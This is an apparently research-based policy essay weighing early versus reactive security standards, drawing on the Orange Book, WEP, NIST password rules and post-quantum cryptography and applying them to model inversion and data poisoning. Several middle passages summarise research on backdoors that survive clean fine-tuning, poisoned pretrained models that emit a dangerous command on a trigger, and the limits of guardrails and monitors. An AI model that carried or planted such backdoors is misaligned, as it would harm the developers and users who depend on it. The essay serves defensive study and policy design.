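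British enforcement has been gentle so far. In the year to March 2026, the product regulator, OPSS, completed more than 100 assessments of connected devices and checked more than 200 manufacturers' policies for receiving reports of flaws. It mainly helped companies correct the breaches it found. OPSS lists its published enforcement actions since October 2025 under construction products and product safety, with no heading for connected-device security.

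## Security standards written before the attacks

People who wrote standards after the Morris worm and Mirai had real damage to study. The US "Orange Book", the first Wi-Fi encryption standard and the post-quantum cryptography standards were written with little or no such evidence, and only the post-quantum standards have turned out well so far. NIST's 2003 password rules were late by the definitions used here, because attackers had been guessing passwords for decades. But they were written with almost no data on the passwords people really choose, so in that respect they resemble an early standard.

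### The Orange Book

The Orange Book grew out of the same Air Force work that had warned about unchecked memory in 1972. The US armed forces wanted to keep secret files on computers that people without a security clearance also used. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the Defense Department paid for special secure systems, then decided in the late 1970s to grade commercial products instead. It published the grading criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. The drafters based them on military requirements and research prototypes rather than a record of thefts.

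The seven classes ran from D (minimal protection) to A1 (a design with a formal proof). A class C2 system had to control who could open a file and record what users did. From B1 upwards, the system also had to label files and users with security levels and stop any program from copying secret data to a place where someone with a lower clearance could read it. The drafters expected manufacturers to reach C2 quickly, add the labels, and move on to B2 and above, the classes they thought the military needed.

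Few manufacturers did. Government evaluators completed 16 evaluations in the first six years and 76 by 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions. Only 15 of the 76 were at B2 or higher. By 1990, just two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2.

The wording caused part of the trouble. An early draft named RACF, an IBM security product, as an example of C2. In 1984 the evaluators gave RACF only C1, apparently because it did not ensure that a new file was free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought such a check would slow the computer too much, although a competing product had one and reached C2. The final text contained no examples, so evaluators and manufacturers had to argue about what its phrases meant. For instance, C2 required access controls on "named objects", and it was unclear whether a channel between two running programs counted. An online forum for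 these questions collected more than 2,500 entries. Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents that the text did not clearly require, and manufacturers hired people to write them solely for the evaluators.

Better wording would not have attracted customers. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 for lack of a market, and IBM gave its B2 system away to a consultancy. A 1987 policy, under the slogan "C2 by '92", told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Evaluations peaked at 17 in 1994, but hardly anyone wanted the security labels. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried them on military email, the system was almost unusable without exceptions to the rules, and the exceptions undermined the mathematical guarantee.

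Schaefer notes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the Orange Book's classes were explicitly for standalone machines, and attackers soon had networks to work with. In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products did no better than the rest. The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book in 1999. In 2014 its American branch concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

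Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before publication, thinks it did more harm than good. The best evidence that it helped is that the features required for its C2 rating are now normal in commercial systems, but he leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway.

### WEP and the TJX card theft

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) was the encryption in the first Wi-Fi standard, which the engineering organisation IEEE published in the late 1990s. Its designers could define the threat without waiting for an incident, since anyone within range can pick up a radio signal.

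WEP combines each packet of data with a stream of random-looking bits, the keystream:

C = P ⊕ RC4(v, k)

C is the encrypted packet and P is the message plus a checksum. The secret key k is usually the same for everyone on the network, and v is a number that travels unencrypted with each packet. The cipher RC4 turns v and k into the keystream. The symbol ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Changing v gives each packet a different keystream, but if two packets use the same v, then

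C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

The keystream has cancelled out, so an eavesdropper who knows one message can read the other. An eavesdropper who knows neither can often work out both from the patterns of ordinary text.

*Intercepting Mobile Communications* (Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, 2001) showed that any product that followed the WEP standard would repeat values of the initialization vector, v. The standard fixed v at 24 bits, or about 16.8 million values. A busy access point that sends 1,500-byte packets at 5 megabits per second uses them all in about 11 hours. If a device picks values at random, the first repeat typically comes after about 5,000 packets, or a few minutes at most. The standard did not even require v to change, and the network cards that the researchers examined restarted v from zero each time someone inserted them into a laptop.

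The checksum could catch random transmission errors, but an attacker could alter a message and adjust the checksum to match without knowing the key. The drafters had settled on 40-bit keys because of US export restrictions. Several manufacturers later offered 104-bit keys, but the longer keys made no difference to either attack.

Cryptographers already knew that reusing a keystream was dangerous and that the kind of checksum WEP used could not stop tampering. Borisov and colleagues think a review before IEEE adopted WEP would almost certainly have caught many of the flaws. Even in 2001, researchers had to pay hundreds of dollars for a copy of the standard to check it.

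By then WEP was in widespread use. In June 2003 IEEE itself recommended moving to a stronger method called WPA. The discount retailer TJX was still using WEP when an intruder got into its systems in July 2005, and TJX did not notice until December 2006. The breach affected an estimated 45 million payment cards, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Report of an Investigation into the Security, Collection and Retention* (2007). TJX believed the intruder first got in through the wireless networks of two American shops. The investigators thought weak encryption may have exposed the customer data, though they also blamed TJX for poor monitoring and for keeping data too long.

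TJX began converting its shops to WPA in October 2005 and took more than a year. It argued that it had moved earlier than most retailers, and the investigators agreed that few others had converted. The first version of the payment card industry's security standard, from December 2004, did not require retailers to use WPA. The version that did came out in September 2006, more than five years after Borisov and colleagues published their attacks.

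### NIST's password rules

In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote an eight-page appendix on password strength for a guide to confirming people's identity online. *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) reports that many organisations adopted its advice to mix character types and change passwords every 90 days. Burr had looked for data on real passwords, found none and was under pressure to finish, according to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*. Gizmodo reports that he relied mostly on a white paper from the 1980s.

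The guide did set a clear target. At the second of its four security levels, NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* allowed an attacker who knew only the user name at most a 1 in 16,384 chance of ever guessing the password. The weak part was the method for estimating that chance. The appendix scored a password policy in bits:

- 4 bits for the first character
- 2 bits for each of the next seven
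- 1.5 bits for each character from the ninth to the twentieth
- 6 extra bits if the policy required capital letters and non-alphabetic characters

The method gave smaller allowances for longer passwords and a bonus for rejecting dictionary words. It then treated a score of H bits as if users chose at random among 2^H passwords. To stay within the target, a website could allow 2^H / 16,384 guesses. A policy requiring eight characters scored 18 bits, which allowed 16 guesses. Requiring capitals and symbols as well raised the score to 24 bits and the limit to 1,024 guesses. By this measure, the added requirement made passwords 64 times harder to guess.

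People don't choose at random, however. NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, the appendix that replaced Burr's, points out that someone who would have picked "password" is likely to satisfy the rule with "Password1!". A policy that requires ten characters, capitals and symbols scores 27 bits, equivalent to about 134 million equally likely passwords, yet "Password1!" complies with it and an attacker would try it early.

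The original guide was written, by its own account, without "much data on the passwords users choose under particular rules". Such data later came from lists of passwords that attackers had stolen and posted online. In 2010 Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues ran standard cracking methods on these lists, one of which held more than 32 million passwords, and reported the results in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*. If the scores had been right, the share of cracked passwords would have risen in proportion to the number of guesses. It did not, because a few passwords are very common and attackers try those first.

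This seems a strong argument for waiting, but some of the evidence was available earlier. Bentham's Gaze, a security blog, points to a 1999 paper by Anne Adams and Angela Sasse on how badly standard password policies suited users. Burr could have learned that users struggled with such rules, even though he could not have measured how attackers guess among millions of real passwords.

NIST rewrote the guidance in June 2017, and Burr told the *Wall Street Journal* that he regretted much of what he had done. A 2024 draft went further and prohibited rules about character types, as readers discussed in the comments on *NIST Recommends Some Common-Sense Password Rules* (Schneier, 2024). The final version followed in July 2025, 22 years after Burr's appendix. According to NIST, that revision alone took almost four years, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. Nobody had to replace any equipment,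 but many companies and public bodies had copied the old rules into their own policies, and each had to change them separately.

### Post-quantum cryptography

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described a method by which a large enough quantum computer could break the most widely used forms of public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network. Nobody had built such a machine when NIST published standards for replacements in August 2024. The replacements run on ordinary computers but rely on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. The standards were still urgent because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once such a machine exists.

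NIST chose the replacements through an open competition:

1. In December 2016 it published the requirements and invited anyone to submit a design by November 2017. Entrants had to publish a full specification and working code.
2. It accepted 69 designs as complete. Outsiders broke several within weeks.
3. It cut the field to 26 in January 2019 and to 15 in July 2020, each time after researchers had published attacks and measured the designs' speed.
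4. In July 2022 it picked four designs to standardise and kept four others for further study.
5. It published draft standards for three of the winners in 2023, took comments, and issued the final versions a year later.

Some designs failed very late. Rainbow was one of the seven finalists in 2020, but in February 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed how to recover a key at its lowest security level in a weekend on a laptop. SIKE was one of the four designs that NIST kept for further study in July 2022, and it was broken less than four weeks later.

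SIKE's secret was a path between two elliptic curves, mathematical objects that older cryptography also uses. To agree on a key, two people each had to publish a curve and the positions of a few extra points. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, used a theorem from 1997 to compute the secret path quickly from those points. Their program needed no quantum computer and recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor.

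Researchers had studied SIKE in the competition for nearly five years, and the idea behind it for eleven, which shows that long public scrutiny does not prove a design is safe. But the scrutiny meant that SIKE failed before anyone had to depend on it. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on live web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with a conventional method, so an attacker would have had to break both.

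AI models have also begun to find weaknesses in proposed standards. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which show who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate in NIST's continuing search for more post-quantum methods, and no production system depended on it. The model took about 60 hours to find the attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, since the world is still choosing its new methods. Green adds that this holds only if AI does not solve all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

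The 2024 standards soon proved useful against a threat other than the quantum computer. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding their methods. The weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. If NIST had waited for a working quantum computer, governments would now have to choose replacements in a hurry.

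Organizations can be slow to adopt a standard even after it is published. More than two years after NIST published its post-quantum standards, Anthropic and OpenAI still planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now. They have since brought that forward to the first half of 2027. Three days before their announcement, eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had backed the US government's call for a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

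It is also too soon to call the standards themselves safe. Two of the three depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve, and a breakthrough on those problems could weaken both. NIST partly allowed for this by basing the third standard, for signatures, on hash functions and by choosing, in March 2025, a backup encryption method based on error-correcting codes.

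### How well the cases fit machine learning

The table compares these cases with the buffer overflow, the connected devices that Mirai exploited, and the two attacks on machine learning.

| Case | Was the threat well defined? | Did a testable defence exist? | Did outsiders attack the draft? | Was the standard easy to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | Yes for shared military computers, no for networks | Partly; evaluators disputed the criteria | Experts and manufacturers commented on it | No; it lasted 16 years |
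| WEP | Yes | Yes, but WEP did not use it | No; they broke the finished standard | No; shops kept it for years |
| Password rules | Yes | Only the target; data to test the rules came later | They could comment, but had little data | The text yes, copied policies no |
| Post-quantum cryptography | Yes | Yes, by years of attempted attacks | Yes, from 2017 | Partly; there are alternatives, but switching is slow |
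| Buffer overflow | Yes, from 1972 | Partly; no method removed every overflow | There was no early draft | The coding rules yes, old code no |
| Connected devices | Yes | Yes; an inspector can look for shared passwords | They commented; the password rule left little to break | The text yes, devices in use no |
| Model inversion | Partly; it depends on the attacker's access and on the secret | Partly; differential privacy has a proof but costs accuracy | They could; researchers already break published defences | The text yes, downloaded models no |
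| Data poisoning | Partly; the strength of attack to plan for is unclear | Only for some models and attacks | They could, but known attacks cover only part of the threat | The text yes, poisoned models no |

A well-defined threat was not enough, since IEEE knew what WEP had to prevent and still got it wrong. Attacks on the draft seem to matter more, because post-quantum cryptography is the only case that clearly had them and the only one of the three early efforts that has gone well. But one success is weak evidence, and NIST had other advantages, including nearly eight years without the pressure of a quantum computer that could break existing encryption. The rule against shared passwords did not need a competition, because an inspector can see directly whether a camera complies. Outside attacks matter most when a defence is too complicated to check by inspection.

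Defences against inversion and poisoning are of that complicated kind, but NIST's competition would be hard to copy for them. Every serious entry had to return the right message or verify the right signature, so the judges could concentrate on security, speed and size. Most defences for machine learning make the model less accurate, so judges would have to decide how much accuracy to give up, and the right answer for a stroke model may be wrong for a spam filter. NIST could also lose SIKE and Rainbow without starting again, because it had many entries that used different kinds of mathematics. There is much less choice of defences against poisoning, particularly for chatbots, because certified training does not suit them.

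A committee could still invite attacks on a draft without holding a competition. If it proposed a leakage test for face-recognition models, for example, it could publish the test a year before adopting it and pay anyone who built a model that passed but still leaked recognisable faces. Such a trial might expose defences like NegLS, which looked strong until researchers adjusted the usual attack. The HAWK result suggests that AI could do some of this work in days, at least where a program can check whether an attack has succeeded. A trial would be less informative for poisoning, because outsiders can only try the kinds of poison they have thought of.

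In one respect, a bad rule may be easier to replace for machine learning than it was for Wi-Fi. Developers release new models much more often than shops replace their wireless equipment, so a corrected test could soon apply to most new models. It would not apply to copies that people have already downloaded, and it could not recover information that the old rule did not require, such as the date a developer collected each web page.

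## The argument for setting standards early

A developer that never recorded when it collected a web page can't reconstruct the date later. That is one reason to set standards before attacks are common, and the full argument has five premises:

1. Inversion and poisoning attacks are feasible and will become cheaper.
2. The companies that build models don't bear the full cost of security failures, so they spend too little on preventing them.
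3. The harm is hard to reverse.
4. Late fixes cost more than early ones.
5. A standard agreed early shapes tools and contracts before habits harden.

### Who makes the argument

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of research on attacks against machine learning, compares two ways of defending a system. A reactive designer waits for an attack, studies it and repairs the system. This approach can't stop an attack that nobody has seen before. A proactive designer lists the likely threats before release, simulates them, adds defences where they are needed, and repeats the process. Biggio and Roli prefer the proactive approach, but they accept that reacting sometimes works better and that designers can't simulate an attack nobody has imagined. Their advice is for designers, and a company can follow it without a standard.

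The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, argued directly for standards in *Warning Signs* (2019). Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues treated inversion and poisoning as early signs of wider trouble and found no widely accepted practices for protecting the data used in machine learning. Three of the four worked for the software companies Immuta and H2O.ai. *Warning Signs* predicted that machine learning would face "significant barriers to adoption" without such protection, which looks wrong in hindsight. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, describes organisations adopting AI faster than they learn to secure it. It cites a 2025 survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them.

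*AI Security Priorities* calls for requirements to be "in place before vulnerable systems are widely deployed". It draws on interviews and a workshop with experts, whose scores put security standards seventh for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. Gil Gekker, the lead author, and two colleagues work for Irregular, which tests and audits the security of AI companies. Another contributor co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The paper discloses that both companies could profit from its recommendations, and independent reviewers at the research organisation RAND checked it for bias. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, so the ranking is weak evidence for the paper's argument, though the companies' interests don't make that argument wrong.

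### Premise 1: the attacks are feasible and will become cheaper

Experiments have settled the first half of this premise, but the evidence for the second half, that costs will fall, is less direct. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began putting their messages inside images, which text filters couldn't read, and that by 2006 and 2007 they were sending huge numbers of them. An attack can therefore go from invention to mass use in about two years, whereas British and European work on connected devices took nearly four years after Mirai to produce a European standard.

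Attackers' methods are also improving. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker chooses a trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning ordinary tasks move the model's weights in similar directions. Later training on clean data is then less likely to erase the backdoor. AI can also do some of the attacker's research, as the discovery of the weakness in HAWK showed.

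None of this proves that criminals will want to use the attacks. Phishing and stolen passwords also get cheaper, and criminals may choose them instead. Filter makers also responded to image spam by adding software that read text in pictures. Spammers then blurred the text with random noise, and filter makers trained new models on the pictures' visual features. The volume of image spam has since declined. Filter makers had a good reason to keep up, because their customers could see every message that got through.

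### Premise 2: builders don't bear the full cost

A patient whose genes leak from a hospital's model is in a different position from a customer with a full inbox. The patient may never learn of the leak, and usually has no contract with the company that built the model. Suppose a defence costs c a year and lowers the yearly chance of a leak by Δp, and a leak does total damage L, of which the company pays a share s. The defence is worth buying for everyone together if

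c < Δp · L

but worth buying for the company only if

c < s · Δp · L

Suppose a leak would do $10 million of damage, the company would pay 20% of it, and a defence would lower the yearly chance of a leak from 3% to 1%. The defence is worth $200,000 a year in total but only $40,000 to the company, so the company would not buy it for $100,000 a year.

Some victims have no connection with the training data. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues give the example of a model that detects anxiety and depression in children from their voices. It can reveal a diagnosis for any child who speaks near a microphone, so a company that protects only the children in its training data leaves most of the people at risk unprotected.

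Privacy law already makes builders pay part of the cost. *Hard to Forget* (2021) notes that organisations often prioritise privacy because they fear lawsuits and reputational damage. It also cites legal scholars who argue that a model could count as personal data. If courts agree, one person's erasure request could oblige a company to retrain a model at its own expense.

Poisoning often hurts the builder directly. Biggio and Roli mention an accusation, which Kaspersky denied, that the antivirus company planted false alarms in VirusTotal, a shared scanning service, to make its competitors' products flag harmless files. If the accusation were true, the first victims would have been the competitors, who already had reason to protect themselves. The premise that others bear the harm fits better when a developer releases a poisoned model for others to build on, or when the maintainer of an image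 list saves effort by not publishing hashes.

Even where the premise holds, a voluntary standard doesn't change the share s. It helps only if ignoring it has consequences under a law, a contract or a court's view of negligence. So this premise supports liability rules at least as strongly as it supports standards.

### Premise 3: the harm is hard to reverse

People can change a leaked password but not their genes or, in practice, their faces. A company that hosts its model can stop further leaks by switching it off, but it can't retrieve what an attacker has already learned. If it has released the model for download, it can't stop the leaks either. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback" of a released model.

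Deleting a record from a model is also harder than it looks. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods for removing the effect of chosen training examples without full retraining. Most seemed to work by the usual membership inference test. For a more sensitive test, the researchers had added faint random noise to some training examples, and they looked for signs of it in the model after the supposed deletion. No method had removed those signs completely. A company could therefore sincerely tell a patient that it had erased their record when traces remained, although a trace isn't a readable record.

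The methods didn't reliably undo poisoning either, even with a full list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing power used for the original training. In one test, 1,250 poisoned pictures cut an image model's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on clean pictures raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for full retraining. But the same method usually failed against targeted attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary ones do, and in directions that clean examples barely affect, so clean training doesn't push it back. They checked this explanation only on simple linear models, and the largest language model they tested had 355 million parameters.

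Poison can also pass unnoticed into models that other companies build from a poisoned one. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean one. Without the trigger, poisoned models produced the dangerous command in at most 0.06% of their outputs. Even with the trigger, the attack seldom worked right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the chat format that the agent would use. A company could download such a model, test it with the right trigger, find little sign of the backdoor, and then activate it through its own harmless training.

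Methods for repairing poisoned models are improving, though nobody can undo a leak. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* describes a way to trace a wrong answer back to the poisoned examples behind it, and retraining without those examples worked against three attacks on image models. Schoepf and Foster's method needs only some of the poisoned examples, and it reduced accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. Neither method helps a developer that hasn't noticed the attack. Retraining can undo poisoning only if the developer has kept its data and can find the poison in it, since any poison it misses may bring the backdoor back.

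### Premise 4: late fixes cost more

Software engineers often say that a mistake costs up to 100 times more to fix late in a project than at the start. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced most versions of the claim to a 1981 book by Barry Boehm, which used data from large systems of the 1970s. One later paper supported the claim with a table of nine supposed studies, of which only one used real project data and four were invented examples.

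Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose programmers logged their working time by the minute. The table shows the median time to fix an error, depending on when the team found it.

| Error made during | Found early | Found late |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (unit test) |
| Requirements | 13 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (system test) |
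| Design | 11 minutes (design review) | 13 minutes (system test) |
| Coding | 10 minutes (code review) | 13 minutes (system test) |

Only the threefold rise for planning errors was statistically significant. The projects were mostly small, with a median team of six, and all used the same disciplined method. The data also stop before delivery, whereas security flaws usually come to light after release. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM have reported ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects after delivery, but the raw figures aren't available. The study therefore doesn't show that late fixes are always cheap, only that nobody should assume the hundredfold figure for ordinary software.

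Models may be harder to fix than old code, which Menzies and colleagues suggest modern tools have made easy to change. A developer whose pretraining data was poisoned may have to repeat the whole training run, even if only a few documents caused the problem.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data for language models of 6.9 billion parameters so that the models would know little about dangerous biology. A keyword search cleared more than 90% of the documents, and a small model checked the rest. This second check took about 0.83% of the computing power used for training, whereas fully retraining a model later would take about 120 times as much as the check. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training meant to restore the knowledge, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added afterwards.

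But a developer pays for the filter on every training run and pays for retraining only if something goes wrong. Let f be the cost of the filter and R the cost of the repair, both as shares of the original training cost. Let p be the chance that poison would force a repair, and q the share of such cases that the filter would prevent. In computing power alone, the filter is worth its cost if

p · q · R > f

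If the filter prevents half the cases and the repair means full retraining, filtering saves computing power only when the chance of a poisoning attack exceeds about 1.7% per training run. Nobody knows whether it does. If the poison entered during fine-tuning, and repeating that step takes 1% of the original computing power, filtering all the pretraining data would use more computing power than it saved, even with an attack on every run. The calculation leaves out the harm done before anyone notices the poison, and including that harm would strengthen the case for early action. It also assumes that a filter for poison would need as little computing power as one for biology, although poison can look like any other text. A developer that was about to train a replacement anyway would also lose much less than a full training run.

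For inversion, the consequences of delay depend mostly on how people access the model. A company can round a hosted model's scores or limit queries to it within days. It has to apply differential privacy during training, so adding that later means retraining the model. If people have already downloaded a model, a later fix won't change their copies.

### Premise 5: an early standard shapes habits

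In 2019 Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues recommended that companies document the names, locations and properties of their training data. ETSI's rule on logging public training data came six years later. With an earlier standard, some developers would probably have built logging into their tools, and more download programs might have checked image hashes.

*AI Security Priorities* also argues that without a common standard, each hospital or bank has to judge the security of an AI system for itself, so they will duplicate work and reach different answers. A shared standard would give them text to put in their contracts.

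This premise has the least direct evidence, because nobody can observe what would have happened with an earlier standard. Early rules can also establish bad habits, as NIST's password advice did. *AI Security Priorities* itself warns against standardising terminology too soon, because that can suppress useful differences in approach. The risk is smaller when standards require records than when they require tests. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues thought a model could never be "certified" as free from risk, and recommended ongoing documentation and monitoring instead of a one-time pass.

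### When reacting works as well

Even if all five premises were true, reacting quickly might be good enough. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, studied this mathematically for a company with a fixed security budget. The company divides the budget among the routes into its systems, and the more it spends on a route, the more an attack by that route costs. The attacker's return is

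return on attack = payoff / cost

After each attack, the company moves some of its budget towards the routes the attacker used. Barth and colleagues proved that, after enough attacks, the attacker's return is at most 1 + ε times what it would be against the best fixed plan. The company can make ε as small as it likes, but the number of attacks needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. The comparison favours planning ahead, because it assumes that whoever makes the fixed plan knows every weakness in advance, which no standards committee does.

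The proof assumes that a company can survive any single attack, move its budget without loss, and see how past attacks happened. A spam filter meets all three conditions, which fits the history of image spam. Inversion fails the third, because the victim may have no record of the attack. It meets the first only for the company, since a hospital can survive a leak that its patients can't reverse. Poisoned pretraining data fails the second, because a company can't recover the money it spent on a training run, and it often fails the third too. These failures remove the best theoretical reason for thinking that waiting is safe, though they don't prove that acting early is better.

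### Which premises hold

| Premise | Model inversion | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible and getting cheaper | Feasible; thieves usually have easier options | Yes, though profiting from it is often hard |
| 2. Builders don't bear the full cost | Yes, although privacy law returns some of it | Partly; builders are often victims too |
| 3. Hard to reverse | Yes | Yes for pretraining data, much less for fine-tuning data |
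| 4. Late fixes cost more | Yes for downloadable models; for hosted models, only if the fix needs retraining | Yes for pretraining data, if attacks are common enough |
| 5. Early standards shape habits | Plausible, with little evidence | Plausible, with the best support for source records and hashes |

For inversion, the case for acting early rests mainly on the second and third premises, because the harm falls on other people and nobody can undo it. The case is strongest for the decision to release a model for download, and weak for limits that a company can add to a hosted model at any time. For poisoning, the case rests mainly on what would be lost by waiting: the records, the original data and the cost of a training run. This supports early rules on keeping records and data, which help against many kinds of poison, much more than an early rule on how much poison a model must withstand.

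## The argument for waiting

In 1980 the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to any new technology. People can control it most easily while it is new, but at that stage they don't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, companies, contracts and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct.

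Waiting makes change more expensive, which is the argument for acting early, but a committee that acts early may not know enough to write a good standard. It may require defences that later fail, address the wrong threat, produce paperwork instead of security, burden small developers, or create a rule that is slow to withdraw.

### Defences that later fail

Researchers who retest published defences usually find them weaker than their inventors reported. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues counted 18 such cases among defences against adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that cause a model to make mistakes.

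The record for model inversion is similar. In a *MIBench* (2024) test on high-resolution images, every defence applied during training failed, even at its recommended settings. One defence did well against attackers who could only query the model. In the 2026 retests by Smith and colleagues, eight of nine defences leaked 1.16 to 6.59 times as much on the main set of faces as the usual attack had suggested. The ninth is a research tool rather than a practical defence, because it gains privacy by deliberately making the model easier to fool.

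A committee that relied on the usual attack to compare defences could have chosen NegLS, which had the lowest leakage of the eight practical defences under that attack but ranked fifth under the stronger ones. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) reports that the usual automated measure may also misjudge how well a defence works. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) concludes that defences "have not kept pace" and that each one reduces accuracy or fidelity, or needs more computing power.

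Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on defences against backdoors and retested 16 of the methods on image models. On the largest and most realistic set of images, only one, Metasift, stopped the backdoors and left the model usable. On a smaller set, with stealthier poison, Metasift cut the model's accuracy to single digits. Such results may surprise people because more than 73% of the defences had been tested on one of two small, easy sets of images, and only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

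These counts aren't failure rates for all defences. Abad and colleagues, for example, chose methods with working public code, and researchers often give the attacker more access than a criminal would have. A defence can be weaker than advertised and still help. On the main set of faces, models protected by any of the eight practical inversion defences leaked less than an unprotected model, even under the strongest attack.

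These defences' failures are a good reason not to require a specific defence in a standard. They are a weaker reason to wait for real incidents, because researchers found the weaknesses by retesting the defences, not by studying incidents. A committee could learn the same things from a year of well-funded attacks on a draft standard, before anyone was harmed.

### Vassilev's proof about fixed guardrails

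If defences keep failing, perhaps any fixed rule will. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, gave this idea a mathematical form in December 2025. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, built on Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev applied it to guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts a chatbot will answer. The proof has four steps:

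1. A policy that forbids one prompt forbids infinitely many, because an attacker can always make the prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many computer programs have a length of n or less, so some forbidden prompts can be written out only by a program longer than n.
3. Suppose a checker could prove this about one of those prompts. A program could then search through all possible proofs, find that prompt and print it. Apart from some fixed instructions, the program would need only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, so for a large enough n the program would be shorter than n.
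4. The prompt would then need a long program and also have a short one, which is impossible. So there are true statements about forbidden prompts that the checker can never prove.

In its June 2026 announcement, NIST concluded that some prompt will always get past any finite set of guardrails. The four steps don't prove this. They show that a checker can't prove how long a program must be to write out a certain prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without that information. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, although it would make the chatbot useless.

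Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved a more precise limit in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. For a model that could produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide, for every possible output, whether it breaks the policy. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run does not, so any filter for that ban makes infinitely many mistakes. Amer and colleagues stress that their result doesn't measure how often a filter errs in ordinary use or show that guardrails are ineffective.

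Vassilev's proof covers attacks made through prompts, so it applies to poisoning and inversion only by analogy. The analogy is imperfect because differential privacy and certified training give guarantees against every attack within a stated limit.

Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule about the meaning or effect of a model's outputs state what error rate it tolerates, for what kind of use and against what attacker. A standard can do the same, though ETSI's duty to withstand attacks states none of these. Amer and colleagues also prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on named actions exactly if it sees every action of a running program and can stop each one. Such a monitor would stop forbidden downloads even by a poisoned agent.

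None of this favours waiting, because if no permanent set of guardrails exists, a committee that waits for one will never set a standard. Vassilev recommends a constant search for new attacks and regular updates to the rules, and NIST's announcement adds plans to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have.

### The wrong threat

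A committee that writes a standard before there are many incidents has to guess what attackers will do, and the research it relies on may be based on wrong assumptions. In nearly every defence paper that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed, the attacker received a random input and could change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no convincing example. Real attackers seldom accept such limits. People who illegally stream boxing matches get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and viewers tolerate the visible changes.

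Many of the papers imagined an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it would be easier to knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because some blow down in the wind.

If regulators had turned this research into a standard in 2018, carmakers might have accepted worse recognition of ordinary signs to protect against an attack that few people had a reason to use. The standard might even have harmed privacy in face recognition, because models that resist small changes to their inputs tend to leak more recognisable faces.

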